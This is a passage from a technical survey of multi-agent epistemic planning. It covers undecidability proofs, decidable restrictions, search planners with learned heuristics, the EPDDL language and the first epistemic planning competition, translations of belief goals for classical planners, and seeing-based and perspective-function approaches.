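The problem is also NP-hard, because it can encode the question of whether a logical formula can be made true. Achilleos gives each variable in the formula its own world and an action that deletes that world. Deleting the world makes the variable false, and keeping it makes the variable true. The goal is the original formula with each variable replaced by "the agent considers this variable's world possible".

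### Achilleos's proof

Emil Post showed in 1946 that no program can tell in every case whether a certain tile puzzle has a solution. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s along the top and another along the bottom. The player must lay a row of tiles in which the top and bottom spell the same string, using each tile as often as they like. Suppose tile 1 has 0 on top and 01 below, and tile 2 has 11 on top and 1 below. Tile 1 followed by tile 2 gives 011 on both lines. For some sets of tiles, no row works.

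Achilleos turns any set of tiles from Post's puzzle into a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the tiles have a matching row. A program that could always tell whether a plan exists would therefore solve the puzzle for every set of tiles, which no program can do.

In the planning problem, the actual world has arrows to the start of two paths, one for the top line and one for the bottom. Each later world on a path carries one symbol. Each path ends in a small loop, containing a world that carries 0 and a world that carries 1, which supplies new symbols. Laying a tile is an action with a separate event for every symbol on the tile. When the update pairs the loop's 0 world with the event for a new 0, it creates a copy of that world, and the arrows between the events put the copies in the right order. Another event preserves the loop so that it can supply symbols for later tiles. For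 the two tiles above, the plan has six steps.

| Action | Top path | Bottom path |
|---|---|---|
| Lay tile 1 | 0 | 01 |
| Lay tile 2 | 011 | 011 |
| Stop laying tiles | 011 | 011 |
| Remove a final 1 | 01 | 01 |
| Remove a final 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a final 0 | empty | empty |

The third action is a public announcement that deletes both loops. It also deletes a marker world that every tile-laying action requires. No action can bring a deleted world back, so the planner can't lay any more tiles. Each removal takes the last world off both paths if both worlds carry the right symbol. If one of them doesn't, its path loses its arrow to another marker world, which stands for "no mistake so far". The goal requires both paths to be empty and to still have their arrows to this marker, so a planner can't recover from a mismatch. The announcement also requires at least one tile, or the planner could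 reach the goal by doing nothing.

Depth 1 is enough for all this because no precondition depends on anything more than one arrow away. For example, a world is the last on its path if none of its arrows lead to a world with a symbol.

In its simplest form, the proof has one agent whose arrows obey no axioms, which Achilleos concedes is not very realistic. With two agents, the result holds even if both obey S5. A path made of only one agent's arrows would not work under S5, because the agent could go directly from any world on it to any other. Achilleos therefore alternates the arrows, so that the first step along a path belongs to agent 1, the next to agent 2, and so on, with a separator between symbols to preserve their order. The path then represents what agent 1 thinks agent 2 considers possible, and so on, as far as the strings require. The single-agent construction also works if the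 arrows are reflexive and symmetric, or reflexive and transitive, but not if they are both symmetric and transitive, because axiom 5 then holds.

Achilleos rules out a general method for deciding when a planner should stop searching, but this doesn't make typical planning problems hard. The problems in the proof exist only to encode tiles, and planners can often solve practical problems with plans a few actions long.

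### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions do make the problem decidable. The simplest is to limit plan length, which leaves finitely many plans to check. Another is to allow only separable actions, in which no two events can have true preconditions in the same world. Each world then pairs with at most one event, so the number of worlds never grows. The tile-laying actions can't be separable, because they have to copy the same loop world several times.

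Separable actions include public announcements and sensing that everyone watches, but not Ann privately telling Ben that she is leaving. That action has two events, Ben hearing the news and nothing happening, and both are possible if Ann is leaving. Giving the second event the precondition $\neg p$ would make the action separable, but Cara, who believes that nothing is happening, would then conclude that Ann is staying.

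Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, restrict the agents' reasoning instead of the form of the actions. They start from S5 for each agent and add an axiom called commutativity:

$$K_iK_j\varphi \to K_jK_i\varphi$$

Burigana and colleagues prove that plan existence is decidable under the axiom that if Ann knows that Ben knows something, then Ben knows that Ann knows it. The order of the operators then stops mattering, so $K_aK_bK_a\varphi$ reduces to $K_aK_b\varphi$, and no chain of "knows that" needs to mention any agent twice. Common knowledge among three agents becomes a single chain of three operators instead of an endless list. Burigana and colleagues also show that two established planning systems already obey the axiom when used to model knowledge, not belief.

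The axiom suits a team whose members can all see who is telling whom what. It fails as soon as Ann overhears Ben discussing her move on the phone, because she then knows that he knows, but he doesn't know that she does. It also removes the generals' difficulty by assumption. When the messenger reaches B, B knows that A knows $p$, so by commutativity A knows that B knows $p$, which means A knows that the messenger got through without being told. This is a serious limitation for social planning, since Ann's problem involves people who are wrong or ignorant about what others know. Even without the axiom, S5 rules out the false belief that she wants Cara to have.

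*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2025) keeps the full logic but limits how deeply the planner reasons. With a bound $b$, the algorithm treats two states as the same if they agree on every formula of modal depth up to $b$. In the generals' case, the messenger is back with A after two successful trips and again after four. These two states differ on "B knows that A knows that B knows $p$", which has depth 3 and is true only in the later state, but they agree on every formula of depth 2 or less. A planner with $b=2$ therefore treats the fourth trip as a return to a state it has already explored.

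For a fixed bound $b$ there are only finitely many states, so the search always ends, although the time it takes can grow as a tower of $b+1$ exponentials. The algorithm starts with a low bound and raises it until it finds a plan, so the plan needs as little depth of reasoning as possible. The depth of the goal doesn't determine how high the bound must go, because actions along the way may have deeper preconditions. If there is no plan, the algorithm may keep raising the bound forever. Planners that translate a problem for classical software also limit the depth, but they must choose the limit before they start.

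### Searching full epistemic states

Most planners for the full logic search until they find a plan or run out of time or memory. Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) built two such planners. EFP uses breadth-first search, which examines every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. PG-EFP uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to choose which state to examine next. Unlike other planners of the time, both could handle common knowledge and beliefs nested to any depth.

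PG-EFP takes its estimates from a planning graph, a device from classical planning. The planner starts with the facts that hold now, adds every fact that some available action could make true, and repeats this without removing any. The number of rounds before the whole goal appears is a rough, usually optimistic estimate of how many actions are needed to reach it. PG-EFP does the same with beliefs. A successor, H-EFP, offers four heuristics, three of them based on planning graphs, and can run them side by side.

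Heuristics for epistemic planning are scarce because a state is a graph of worlds and arrows instead of a list of facts. Graph neural networks can learn from such graphs, so Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani use one in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* to estimate how many actions separate a state from the nearest goal. The network receives the worlds as nodes and the agents' arrows as labelled edges. Their planner, called deep, is a new version of EFP.

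To train the network, the researchers run a depth-limited search on small problems. The search explores action sequences up to a fixed length, then works backwards from the goals it reached to label each state with its distance from the goal. Ten actions and plans of up to 25 steps would give about $10^{25}$ sequences, so the search prunes branches at random and caps the number of states it visits. This produces thousands of labelled states from one problem within minutes. Most of them are close to a goal, so the researchers limit the share of examples at any one distance. They also discard states from which the search found no goal. They add the goal to the graph as extra nodes, because a network trained on states alone would learn distances to one particular goal.

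The researchers also compared three ways to turn each world into numbers. They tried numbering the worlds in order of appearance, listing the truth value of every fact, and hashing those values into a single number. Hashing worked best even though it discards any similarity between worlds that differ in one fact, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the pattern of arrows.

How deep used the estimate mattered more than the encoding. When deep always moved to the state that looked closest to the goal, it solved 49 of 79 problems. When it added the number of actions already taken to the estimate, it solved 75. A slightly wrong estimate can lead the search down a long, unpromising path, and counting the steps so far helps the search avoid this. Since the network may overestimate a distance, deep can't guarantee the shortest plan.

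The main experiment compares the network with breadth-first search inside the same planner. The test problems were not in the training data, and each had a ten-minute limit. The figures for states and time are averages over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved.

| Test problems | Solved, network | Solved, breadth-first | States examined, network | States examined, breadth-first | Seconds, network | Seconds, breadth-first |
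|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Collaboration and Communication | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Coin in the Box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 | 6.51 | 5.09 |
| Selective Communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

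The last row also includes six problems from another domain, and each method solved five of them. Overall, the network cut the number of states examined by about three quarters but saved no time, because it is slow to run. The current version evaluates states one at a time, and the researchers expect large gains from evaluating them in batches, so they judge the method by the number of states examined.

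Grapevine is the most important exception here because it is the benchmark closest to Ann's problem. Few action sequences lead to the goal, and problems that look alike can need quite different plans, so a slightly wrong estimate misdirects the search. On the Grapevine problems that both methods solved, the network examined fewer states than plain breadth-first search, but it failed on two that breadth-first search solved. In Assembly Line, the problems differ only in how deeply the beliefs are nested, which gave the network little to learn from. The network's design may also contribute, because information passes along the arrows only twice. Each world's description therefore draws on worlds at most two arrows away, while a belief nested three deep depends on worlds three arrows away.

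The researchers also trained one network on two kinds of problem, "Collaboration and Communication" and "Grapevine", and tested it on all the kinds. It solved 55 of 59 problems, as did breadth-first search. It examined about a quarter fewer states (288 against 389) but took three times as long. On a set of 75 problems, it solved 64, while the four heuristics from H-EFP solved 62, 58, 54 and 37. So a learned estimate can match the best hand-made one, and it also works on unfamiliar problems.

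The evidence for scaling is weaker. Breadth-first search solves 92% of the main test problems, typically in under a second and with plans of about six actions, so a heuristic has little room to improve on it. The researchers also did not run any of the planners that translate problems for classical software, so their results do not show which approach is faster.

### A common language and a first competition

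Comparisons between epistemic planners have been incomplete because most planners have had their own input language, and some have had none. Huang and colleagues' results for MEPK have typical gaps, where nobody had encoded a problem for a rival planner. Classical planning overcame this difficulty with a shared language, PDDL, and a regular competition that began in 1998. EPDDL, Burigana and Fabiano's language from January 2026, is the epistemic counterpart of PDDL. They also organised the first International Epistemic Planning Competition.

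A PDDL problem has two parts, a domain that describes the actions and a problem file that gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. EPDDL adds a third part, a library of action types. For Ann's problem, the library would define a private announcement once, with its events and the arrows of listeners and bystanders. The domain would specify only that telling is a private announcement of a given fact and who counts as a listener, and the problem file would name Ann, Ben and Cara and give the goal.

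The library also determines which part of dynamic epistemic logic a problem uses. One library might contain only public announcements, and another might add secret physical actions. Developers whose planner handles only some types can therefore state exactly which problems it accepts, and two planners with different limits can compete on the types they share. Planners that don't use dynamic epistemic logic can take part by translating EPDDL into their own format. To help their developers, the organisers supplied a toolkit, plank, which reads EPDDL, checks whether a plan is valid and includes a simple breadth-first planner to build on.

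According to its *Call for Domains*, the International Planning Competition had basic, intermediate and hard levels. Problems at the first two levels had to use the official libraries, while hard problems came with their own. Competitors could also submit problems. The organisers accepted that this might help a team on its own problems, because they wanted to encourage good submissions.

*Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) announced that teams had to submit their source code by 30 April 2026, after which the organisers accepted only bug fixes. The organisers ran every planner themselves on problems hidden from the teams, so that nobody could tune a planner to the test. A planner had to return a list of actions, or "null" if it found no plan. Since plan existence is undecidable, no planner for the full language is guaranteed to return "null" whenever that is the right answer.

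Planners were ranked first by the number of correct solutions, then by the range of problems they could handle, and finally by their use of time and memory, so a slow planner that solved one more problem than a fast one would beat it. This ranking would have favored breadth-first search over deep's neural network on the 66 test problems above.

The competition was part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, which scheduled the announcement of results for 1 July (ICAPS, 2026). Second place went to DEPTH ("DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics"), by Halim Djerroud of the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines (UVSQ). UVSQ's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026) describes it as a planner for dynamic epistemic logic with an original heuristic search strategy, aimed at particularly complex problems.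 Djerroud works in a robotics group, and the university mentions robots that collaborate with people as one use for such planners.

The university didn't name the winner or give any scores, and DEPTH's second place doesn't show how many problems it solved or how deeply the beliefs in them were nested. The organisers planned to publish the planners, problems and results together after the competition. Researchers could then run deep and the older planners on the same problems and see how far each gets before its search becomes too large.

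## Translating belief goals for ordinary planners

Some planners avoid epistemic states by treating beliefs as ordinary facts. Classical planners, which researchers have been making faster for decades, search through lists of facts. If "Ben believes that Ann is leaving" were one fact on such a list, a classical planner could handle it like "the parcel is at the post office", with no notion of possible worlds. Muise and colleagues introduced a translation of this kind in 2015 and published a fuller version in 2022. Their translation limits the beliefs that a problem can mention to a finite set, then adds effects to each action so that related beliefs change together.

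### Beliefs as single facts

The only formulas allowed are restricted modal literals. Each is an atom or its negation, preceded by a chain of operators, with no "and" or "or" inside. Write $\hat B_b p$ for "Ben considers $p$ possible", which is short for $\neg B_b \neg p$. The grammar is then

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg p \mid B_i\varphi \mid \hat B_i\varphi.$$

Gerhard Lakemeyer and Yves Lespérance gave the name "proper epistemic knowledge base" to a finite set of such literals.

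Ann's goal fits this format. $B_b p$ is already a literal, and "Cara doesn't believe $p$" is the literal $\hat B_c \neg p$. The third part, that Cara believes Ben has no view, contains an "and", but believing two things together is the same as believing each of them, so it splits into the literals $B_c\hat B_b p$ and $B_c\hat B_b\neg p$.

"Or" doesn't split in this way, and leaving "or" out makes reasoning much simpler. Suppose Ben believes $p$, that Ann will leave, and $p \to q$, that if she leaves, her flat will be free. From these he can infer $q$. But $p \to q$ means "not $p$, or $q$", so it isn't a restricted modal literal. Muise and colleagues show that literals in a consistent set never combine to produce a new one. A single literal still has consequences, because by axiom D anyone who believes something also considers it possible. For example, $B_cB_b p$ implies $\hat B_cB_b p$, $B_c\hat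 B_b p$ and $\hat B_c\hat B_b p$. A program can list all such consequences before planning starts.

The whole list describes the beliefs of one agent, whom Muise and colleagues call the root agent. If Ann is the root agent, the fact $B_b p$ means that Ann believes that Ben believes $p$. The facts $p$ and $\neg p$ are separate, and if neither is on the list, Ann has no view on $p$.

Everything Ann attributes to Cara therefore begins with $B_c$ or $\hat B_c$. In the 2015 version, a procedure called projection picks out the facts beginning with $B_c$, removes that operator and treats the result as Cara's planning problem. Ann can use projection to check whether, as far as Ann can tell, Cara believes there is a way to get milk.

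### Counting the facts

Suppose a problem has $P$ atoms and $n$ agents, and the modeller allows beliefs nested up to depth $d$. With no operators there are $2P$ literals, since each atom can appear with or without "not". An operator in front can belong to any of $n$ agents and can be either "believes" or "considers possible", which gives $2n$ choices for every layer. The number of facts is therefore at most

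$$2P\left(1 + 2n + (2n)^2 + \dots + (2n)^d\right).$$

For one secret and three agents:

| Depth limit | Calculation | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × (1 + 6) | 14 |
| 2 | 2 × (1 + 6 + 36) | 86 |
| 3 | 2 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) | 518 |

Some of these facts are redundant, because $B_bB_b p$ is equivalent to $B_b p$. Dropping them would leave 254 facts at depth 3. The translator apparently keeps them, since the sizes Muise and colleagues report match the full formula.

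Doubling the number of atoms doubles the number of facts, although a quantity such as a price needs an atom for every value it can take. Each extra layer of nesting multiplies the number of facts by about $2n$ for $n$ agents. Leaving belief operators off atoms that don't need them therefore saves many facts. The 2015 version of Grapevine with four agents had twelve atoms, four for secrets and eight for who is in which of two rooms. At depth 2 that gives 2 × 12 × 73 = 1,752 facts. The 2022 version lets the modeller declare some atoms "always known", meaning that their value is common knowledge at every moment. Only the secrets then need nested beliefs, so this version needs just 628 facts even though it has a third room.

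A finite list of facts also means a finite number of states, so the search always ends, unlike a search through unrestricted epistemic states. If the finite search finds no plan, none exists within the restricted language and the chosen depth, though one may exist outside them.

### Translating a "share" action

The 2022 input language writes `[b]` for "Ben believes" and `<b>` for "Ben considers possible". The main line of Grapevine's action for sharing a secret, which Muise and colleagues print in an appendix, is

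`(when (and (at ?a2 ?l) <?a2>(secret ?as)) [?a2](secret ?as))`

`?a2` is a listener, `?l` is the room and `?as` is the person whose secret it is. A listener who is in the room and considers the secret possible comes to believe it, but one who is already convinced that it is false doesn't change their mind. A separate line makes being in the room the condition for noticing the action.

Suppose Ann shares her news $p$ in room 1. For Ben, the translator fills in the variables and gets one conditional effect: if he is in room 1 and $\hat B_b p$ holds, add $B_b p$. It then applies a few general rules to this effect, and to the effects that those rules produce:

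- Adding a fact deletes its negation.
- Adding a fact adds its consequences, and deleting a fact deletes whatever implies it.
- If Ann can't tell whether an effect's condition holds, she stops believing the opposite of the effect.
- Anyone who notices the action, and believes that the effect's condition holds, believes the effect.

With a depth limit of 2, the main results for Ben as listener and Cara as bystander are as follows.

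| Condition | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is in room 1 and $\hat B_b p$ | $B_b p$, $\hat B_b p$ | $\hat B_b \neg p$, $B_b \neg p$ |
| Ben is in room 1, and Ann can't tell whether he considers $p$ possible | none | $\hat B_b \neg p$ |
| Ben and Cara are in room 1 and $B_c\hat B_b p$ | $B_cB_b p$, $\hat B_cB_b p$, $B_c\hat B_b p$, $\hat B_c\hat B_b p$ | $\hat B_c\hat B_b\neg p$, $B_c\hat B_b\neg p$, $\hat B_cB_b\neg p$, $B_cB_b\neg p$ |

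In the second row, Ben may or may not be open to persuasion. Ann can't conclude that he believes her, but she can no longer be sure that he has doubts.

If Cara is in room 1, she also hears the news, and the third row deletes $B_c\hat B_b\neg p$, which Ann's goal requires. If Cara is in room 2, neither happens and the goal holds. Everyone sees who moves between rooms, so this is the kitchen plan that failed earlier because Cara grew suspicious. It succeeds here only because the action has no effect that makes people suspicious when others leave together. A modeller who wants Cara to become suspicious has to add that effect by hand.

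Muise and colleagues prove that the translated problem has a plan exactly when the restricted belief problem does, but the modeller's description of who learns what may still be wrong. Fabiano, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *E-PDDL*, object that the input language requires modellers to state every change of belief explicitly, and that people easily get the intricate ones wrong. This seems too harsh for sharing a secret, where the modeller writes one effect and one condition for noticing, and the rules supply the rest. The objection is fairer for actions that bystanders notice without learning the result, such as peeking at a coin.

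### How far the method scales

The 2022 experiments include Thief, Corridor and Grapevine problems. In Thief, where a thief distracts guards to steal something, the planner answers all the questions posed in earlier research in a fraction of a second. In Corridor, people in the same and neighbouring rooms can hear an agent speak. Agents can lie in both Corridor and Grapevine. Each Grapevine range below covers three problems, with goals of two, four and eight beliefs.

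| Problem | Agents | Depth | Facts | Steps in plan | Translation (seconds) | Search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 54 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Corridor | 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 8 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 8 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 222,262 | none found | 1,776.10 | out of memory |
| Corridor | 7 | 5 | – | none found | out of memory | – |
| Grapevine | 4 | 1 | 116 | 4–12 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.07–0.08 |
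| Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 628 | 5–27 | 13.02–13.37 | 1.37–2.35 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 1 | 340 | 4–16 | 5.47–5.52 | 0.65–1.95 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4,436 | 5–17 | 253.69–260.27 | 303.81–337.48 |

Muise and colleagues identify translation as the bottleneck, and in Corridor it takes most of the time. Planners that work out beliefs during the search, instead of listing them all beforehand, avoid this delay. But in Grapevine with eight agents and depth 2, the search takes longer than the translation. The planner needs about five minutes to find a five-step plan, although the problem has fewer facts than a Corridor problem it solves in under a second. This is probably because there are so many possible actions. Any of eight agents can share or deny any of eight secrets in any of three rooms, which makes 384 ways of speaking, each with its own long list of effects.

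Long plans are less of a problem. In another set of tasks, three or four agents search rooms for survivors and decide what to tell each other. The plans have between 14 and 73 steps, yet the planner's search takes less than a second in 18 of the 20 problems. The other two take 11 and 18 seconds.

The method also benefits from improvements in classical planners. Muise and colleagues ran the same translated problems on an older and a newer version of one planner. The newer version cut search time from 216 seconds to 2.35 on one Grapevine problem and from 1,608 seconds to 18 on one of the survivor problems. Its plans weren't always shorter, and on that Grapevine problem the plan grew from 22 steps to 27.

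Translation also did better in a comparison with EFP 2.0, a later version of the planner EFP that searches full epistemic states. On six Grapevine problems with four agents, Muise and colleagues' planner took less than ten seconds per problem, while EFP 2.0 took between 39 seconds and 57 minutes on four and ran past the one-hour limit on two. Part of the gap comes from irrelevant facts. When the researchers removed by hand everything that didn't bear on the goal, EFP 2.0 solved one of the depth-2 problems in 0.91 seconds, compared with 9.28 for the translation.

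MEPK, the planner that revises nested beliefs directly, ran out of memory within seconds on the smallest Grapevine problem. Muise and colleagues say this isn't a fair test, because they had converted their own translated problem for MEPK, and this turned fewer than 100 lines of input into more than 12,000. They add that MEPK copes better with deep nesting and can reason with "or", which their own planner can't.

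### What the restriction loses

A restricted modal literal can't contain an "or", which rules out "Ben believes that Ann is moving to Oslo or Lisbon". It also rules out "Ben knows whether the landlord will agree", which means that Ben knows the landlord will agree or knows the landlord won't. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, which builds on the same translation, allows a goal to list alternatives, any one of which is enough. That would cover "Ben knows whether" as a goal in its own right, but not an "or" inside someone's belief, as in "Cara believes that Ben knows whether".

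An example from the 2022 appendix shows how a planner can miss a valid plan as a result. Alice and Bob can each look at a secret in an envelope while the other watches, and the goal is for Bob to believe that Alice believes the secret. If Bob looks first, he believes the secret, and when he then sees Alice look, he concludes that she believes it too. If Alice looks first, Bob ought to remember that she now believes either the secret or its opposite, and work out which when he looks. The planner can't store that either-or fact, so it rejects this order, although it would work just as well with real people.

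The planner can also underestimate what people will work out. Agents in a Kripke model believe every consequence of their beliefs, but agents in the translated problem combine two beliefs only if the modeller has written an effect for it. If Cara learns that Ann's lease ends in June and that Ann is leaving the day it ends, the planner may still treat the month of the move as secret.

The depth limit is a further restriction, since the modeller has to choose it before planning. Ann's goal needs depth 2. A planner limited to depth 2 would miss any plan that depended on what Cara thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks, and the modeller would get no hint that a higher limit would help.

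Muise and colleagues give several reasons for restricting the language. Classical planners typically don't support "or" even for plain facts, so adding beliefs without "or" doesn't remove anything those planners could already express. Allowing "or" would make the translation grow far faster, doubly exponentially in the worst case. They also report that most of the interesting applications they have found need beliefs nested only one or two levels deep, and argue that the field will need restricted languages to move beyond puzzles.

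The reply about depth is convincing for goals like Ann's. The reply about "or" is weaker, because asking somebody a question, or watching them find something out, usually produces the kind of belief that the language excludes. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that "knowing whether" is by far the most common such case in their applications, and they plan to add it.

### Starting from what everyone knows

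Kominis and Geffner (2015), in *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, also translate belief goals for classical planners, but they restrict the situations they cover rather than the formulas. All agents start with the same set of possible initial states, physical actions have predictable effects, and everyone knows which actions take place. An agent can still learn things privately by looking.

In their example, agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ are in rooms 1, 2 and 3 of a row of four. Agent $a$ can find out whether $q$ is true by going to room 2. Anything $a$ says carries to the neighbouring rooms. The goal is for $c$, but not $b$, to learn whether $q$ is true.

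The initial state is either $s_1$, where $q$ is true, or $s_2$, where it is false. For each, the planner tracks what the world would be like now if it had started there. It also tracks which agents can tell the two initial states apart, and at first none can. Agent $a$ moves to room 2 and looks, and can then tell them apart. It walks on to room 4 and speaks. Agent $c$, next door, can now tell them apart too, but $b$ is two rooms away and still can't.

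Knowledge follows from these two kinds of record. Write $L/s$ for "$L$ is true now if $s$ was the initial state", and $D_i(s,s')$ for "agent $i$ can tell $s$ from $s'$". Then

$$K_iL/s \quad\text{exactly when}\quad L/s \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{s'} \left(L/s' \vee D_i(s,s')\right).$$

Agent $i$ knows $L$ if $L$ is true now and would also be true had the plan begun in any other initial state that $i$ can't rule out. The planner needs this definition only for the statements that appear in the problem, so deep nesting adds little computation, and "knows whether" causes no difficulty.

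Uncertainty increases the time needed because the translation grows with the square of the number of initial states. Each fact that nobody knows at the start can double that number. In the muddy children puzzle, three children give 8 initial states and seven give 128. With the fastest planner tested, the total time rises from 0.02 seconds for three children to 55 seconds for seven. One of the other planners fails on seven children.

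The method assumes that everyone knows which actions take place, which rules out most of what Ann wants to do. In the corridor, $b$ doesn't learn whether $q$ is true, but it does know that $a$ has told $c$. Likewise, Cara would know that Ann had told Ben something. The method also represents knowledge instead of belief, so no plan could give Cara a false belief about Ben. It suits cooperation better than deception, and *Multiagent Online Planning with Nested Beliefs and Dialogue*, a later paper by Kominis and Geffner, extends it to agents who share a goal and choose one action at a time.

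### Persuasion with belief bases

Fernandez Davila, Longin, Lorini and Maris (2021) address a problem closer to Ann's in *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning*. They define cognitive planning as one agent planning to change another's beliefs and intentions. They limit the other agent's reasoning by using Lorini's belief bases, in which an agent explicitly believes only the formulas stored in its base.

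The planning agent, a machine, believes everything that follows from its information, while the human has only explicit beliefs. A statement such as "she explicitly believes that tennis is cheap" can therefore be treated as an atom, whatever formula it contains, even one with "or". A SAT solver, which determines whether a propositional formula can be true, can then check whether a goal follows from the machine's information. Checking whether a formula in this fragment can be true is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic.

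When the machine acts by providing information, deciding whether a plan exists is in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, or $\text{NP}^{\text{NP}}$. Roughly, a program could guess a list of things to say and then make a single call to a SAT solver to check that they achieve the goal. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe to be harder. The difference arises because the machine's actions only add information. Telling somebody the same thing twice achieves nothing, so a plan never needs more steps than there are things to say.

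In their example, a doctor has advised a woman to exercise regularly, and an artificial assistant tries to persuade her to take up a suitable sport. The assistant has information about the sports and what she wants from one. She will intend to take up a sport if she believes it meets her wishes, so the assistant looks for facts that would convince her. Suppose she wants something sociable and cheap. If she already believes tennis is sociable, the plan is to tell her what the local courts charge.

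This gives the planner a reason for the other person's choice. Muise and colleagues' planner has no such reason because it assumes control of everyone's actions. But the modeller has to supply the rule connecting the woman's beliefs to her intentions, and the reason is only as good as that rule. Because she has only explicit beliefs, the modeller must also supply every other inference she is supposed to make. To send Cara out for milk in this way, Ann would need a rule that Cara goes to the shop whenever she wants milk and believes there is none. If Cara would in fact drink her coffee black instead, the planner will still count the plan as a success.

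## Working out beliefs from what each agent has seen

A translated problem lists every belief as a fact, and each action has to update all the facts it affects. Some planners instead store only the state of the world, including who is in a position to see what, and work out a belief when a goal or precondition depends on it. This approach assumes that agents know things because they have seen them or learned them in a way that works like seeing.

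### Knowing as seeing

Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, start from "agent $i$ sees $p$", written $S_ip$, which means that $i$ knows whether $p$ is true. What $i$ knows then follows from what $i$ sees and what is true:

$$K_i p \leftrightarrow p \wedge S_i p \qquad\qquad K_i\neg p \leftrightarrow \neg p \wedge S_i p$$

Suppose Ben has phoned the landlord about ending Ann's lease early, and $q$ is again "the landlord agrees". Ben now knows the answer, so $S_bq$ holds. Ann watched him make the call but hasn't heard the answer, so $S_aS_bq$ holds but $S_aq$ doesn't. She knows that Ben knows whether the landlord agrees, so she knows whom to ask. Muise and colleagues' restricted literals can't express this situation.

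Nested knowledge also reduces to seeing. Ann knows that Ben knows $q$ exactly when

$$q \wedge S_aq \wedge S_bq \wedge S_aS_bq.$$

Every formula of the logic can be rewritten as a combination of such atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and a classical planner can treat the atoms as plain facts. Plan existence is therefore PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* (2021) extends the logic with an operator for "it is common knowledge whether". Deciding whether a formula can be true is still NP-complete, as in propositional logic.

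Cooper and colleagues tested the method on a problem in which a student wants to read an exam in the teacher's office without the teacher knowing. If the teacher always closes the door when she leaves, the office is open only while she is inside, and the planner finds no plan. If she can open the door without going in, the planner has the student slip in, read the exam and leave. They also tested it on the gossip problem, where each person starts with one secret and two people who talk on the phone exchange everything they know. For five people, the planner found six calls after which everyone knows every secret, except that person 1 doesn't know person 2's. If everyone must also know what the others know, no plan exists, because person 1 can learn that person 3 knows person 2's secret only in a call that also passes on that secret.

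The low complexity comes with limitations. An agent can know "$p$ or $q$" only by seeing $p$ or seeing $q$, so it always knows which is true. Agents also cannot have false beliefs, and they remember only what the modeller keeps in the state. If the teacher caught the student reading, she would forget it when she left the office. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by forbidding the teacher to leave once she has seen the student reading, and they admit that the rule is counter-intuitive.

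### Perspective functions

Hu and colleagues generalised this idea in 2019, and *Planning with Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2022) developed it fully. A state gives each variable a value, and a perspective function $f_i$ takes a state and returns the part that agent $i$ sees. The modeller writes this function for each problem. For Grapevine and Corridor, it only has to compare the speaker's room with the listener's.

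One of their test problems is a social network of five people, $a$ to $e$, who can each read their own page and their friends' pages. The friendships are $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$, $b$–$e$, $c$–$d$ and $d$–$e$. Person $d$ can read the pages of $a$, $c$, $d$ and $e$. But $a$ can't read $e$'s page, so of the pages $d$ can read, $a$ can read only those of $a$, $c$ and $d$. This smaller set, $f_d(f_a(s))$, determines what $a$ knows about what $d$ knows.

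The planner can use this to keep a secret. To pass a three-part message to $a$ alone, it posts one part on each of the pages of $a$, $b$ and $c$, because only $a$ can read all three. When the others want to organise a surprise party for $a$, the planner reports that they can't, since $a$ can read every page that $c$ can. Once $c$ and $e$ become friends, the planner posts the details on $e$'s page, which everyone but $a$ can read.

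A perspective function can be any program that meets three conditions:

- $f_i(s) \subseteq s$. Agents see only what is there, so what they know is true.
- $f_i(f_i(s)) = f_i(s)$. Agents see that they see what they see.
- If $s \subseteq s'$, then $f_i(s) \subseteq f_i(s')$. Adding information to a state never hides anything an agent saw before.

During the search, the planner tracks only the world state. To check whether a formula such as $K_aS_dv$ holds, it passes the state and the formula to an outside function, which applies the perspective functions and returns the answer. It checks only the knowledge that a goal or action mentions. For a Corridor problem with seven agents and formulas nested three deep, it needs 15 facts, compared with 5,950 after translation.

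An agent's perspective usually leaves some variables blank. A blank can't count as false, because then Ben would seem to know that the landlord had refused before Ben had phoned. Trying every way of filling in the blanks gives an exact answer, but the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of blanks. Hu and colleagues therefore use three truth values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for whatever the perspective leaves undetermined. "Not" turns a value $x$ into $1-x$, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. An agent sees whether a formula is true if the formula has the value 0 or 1 in that agent's perspective.

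This takes only polynomial time, but it misses some logical truths. For someone who hasn't seen a coin, "it shows heads" and "it doesn't show heads" both have the value ½, so "it does or it doesn't" does too. Hu and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives the exact answer for formulas without such hidden logical connections, which include most goals a planner would meet.

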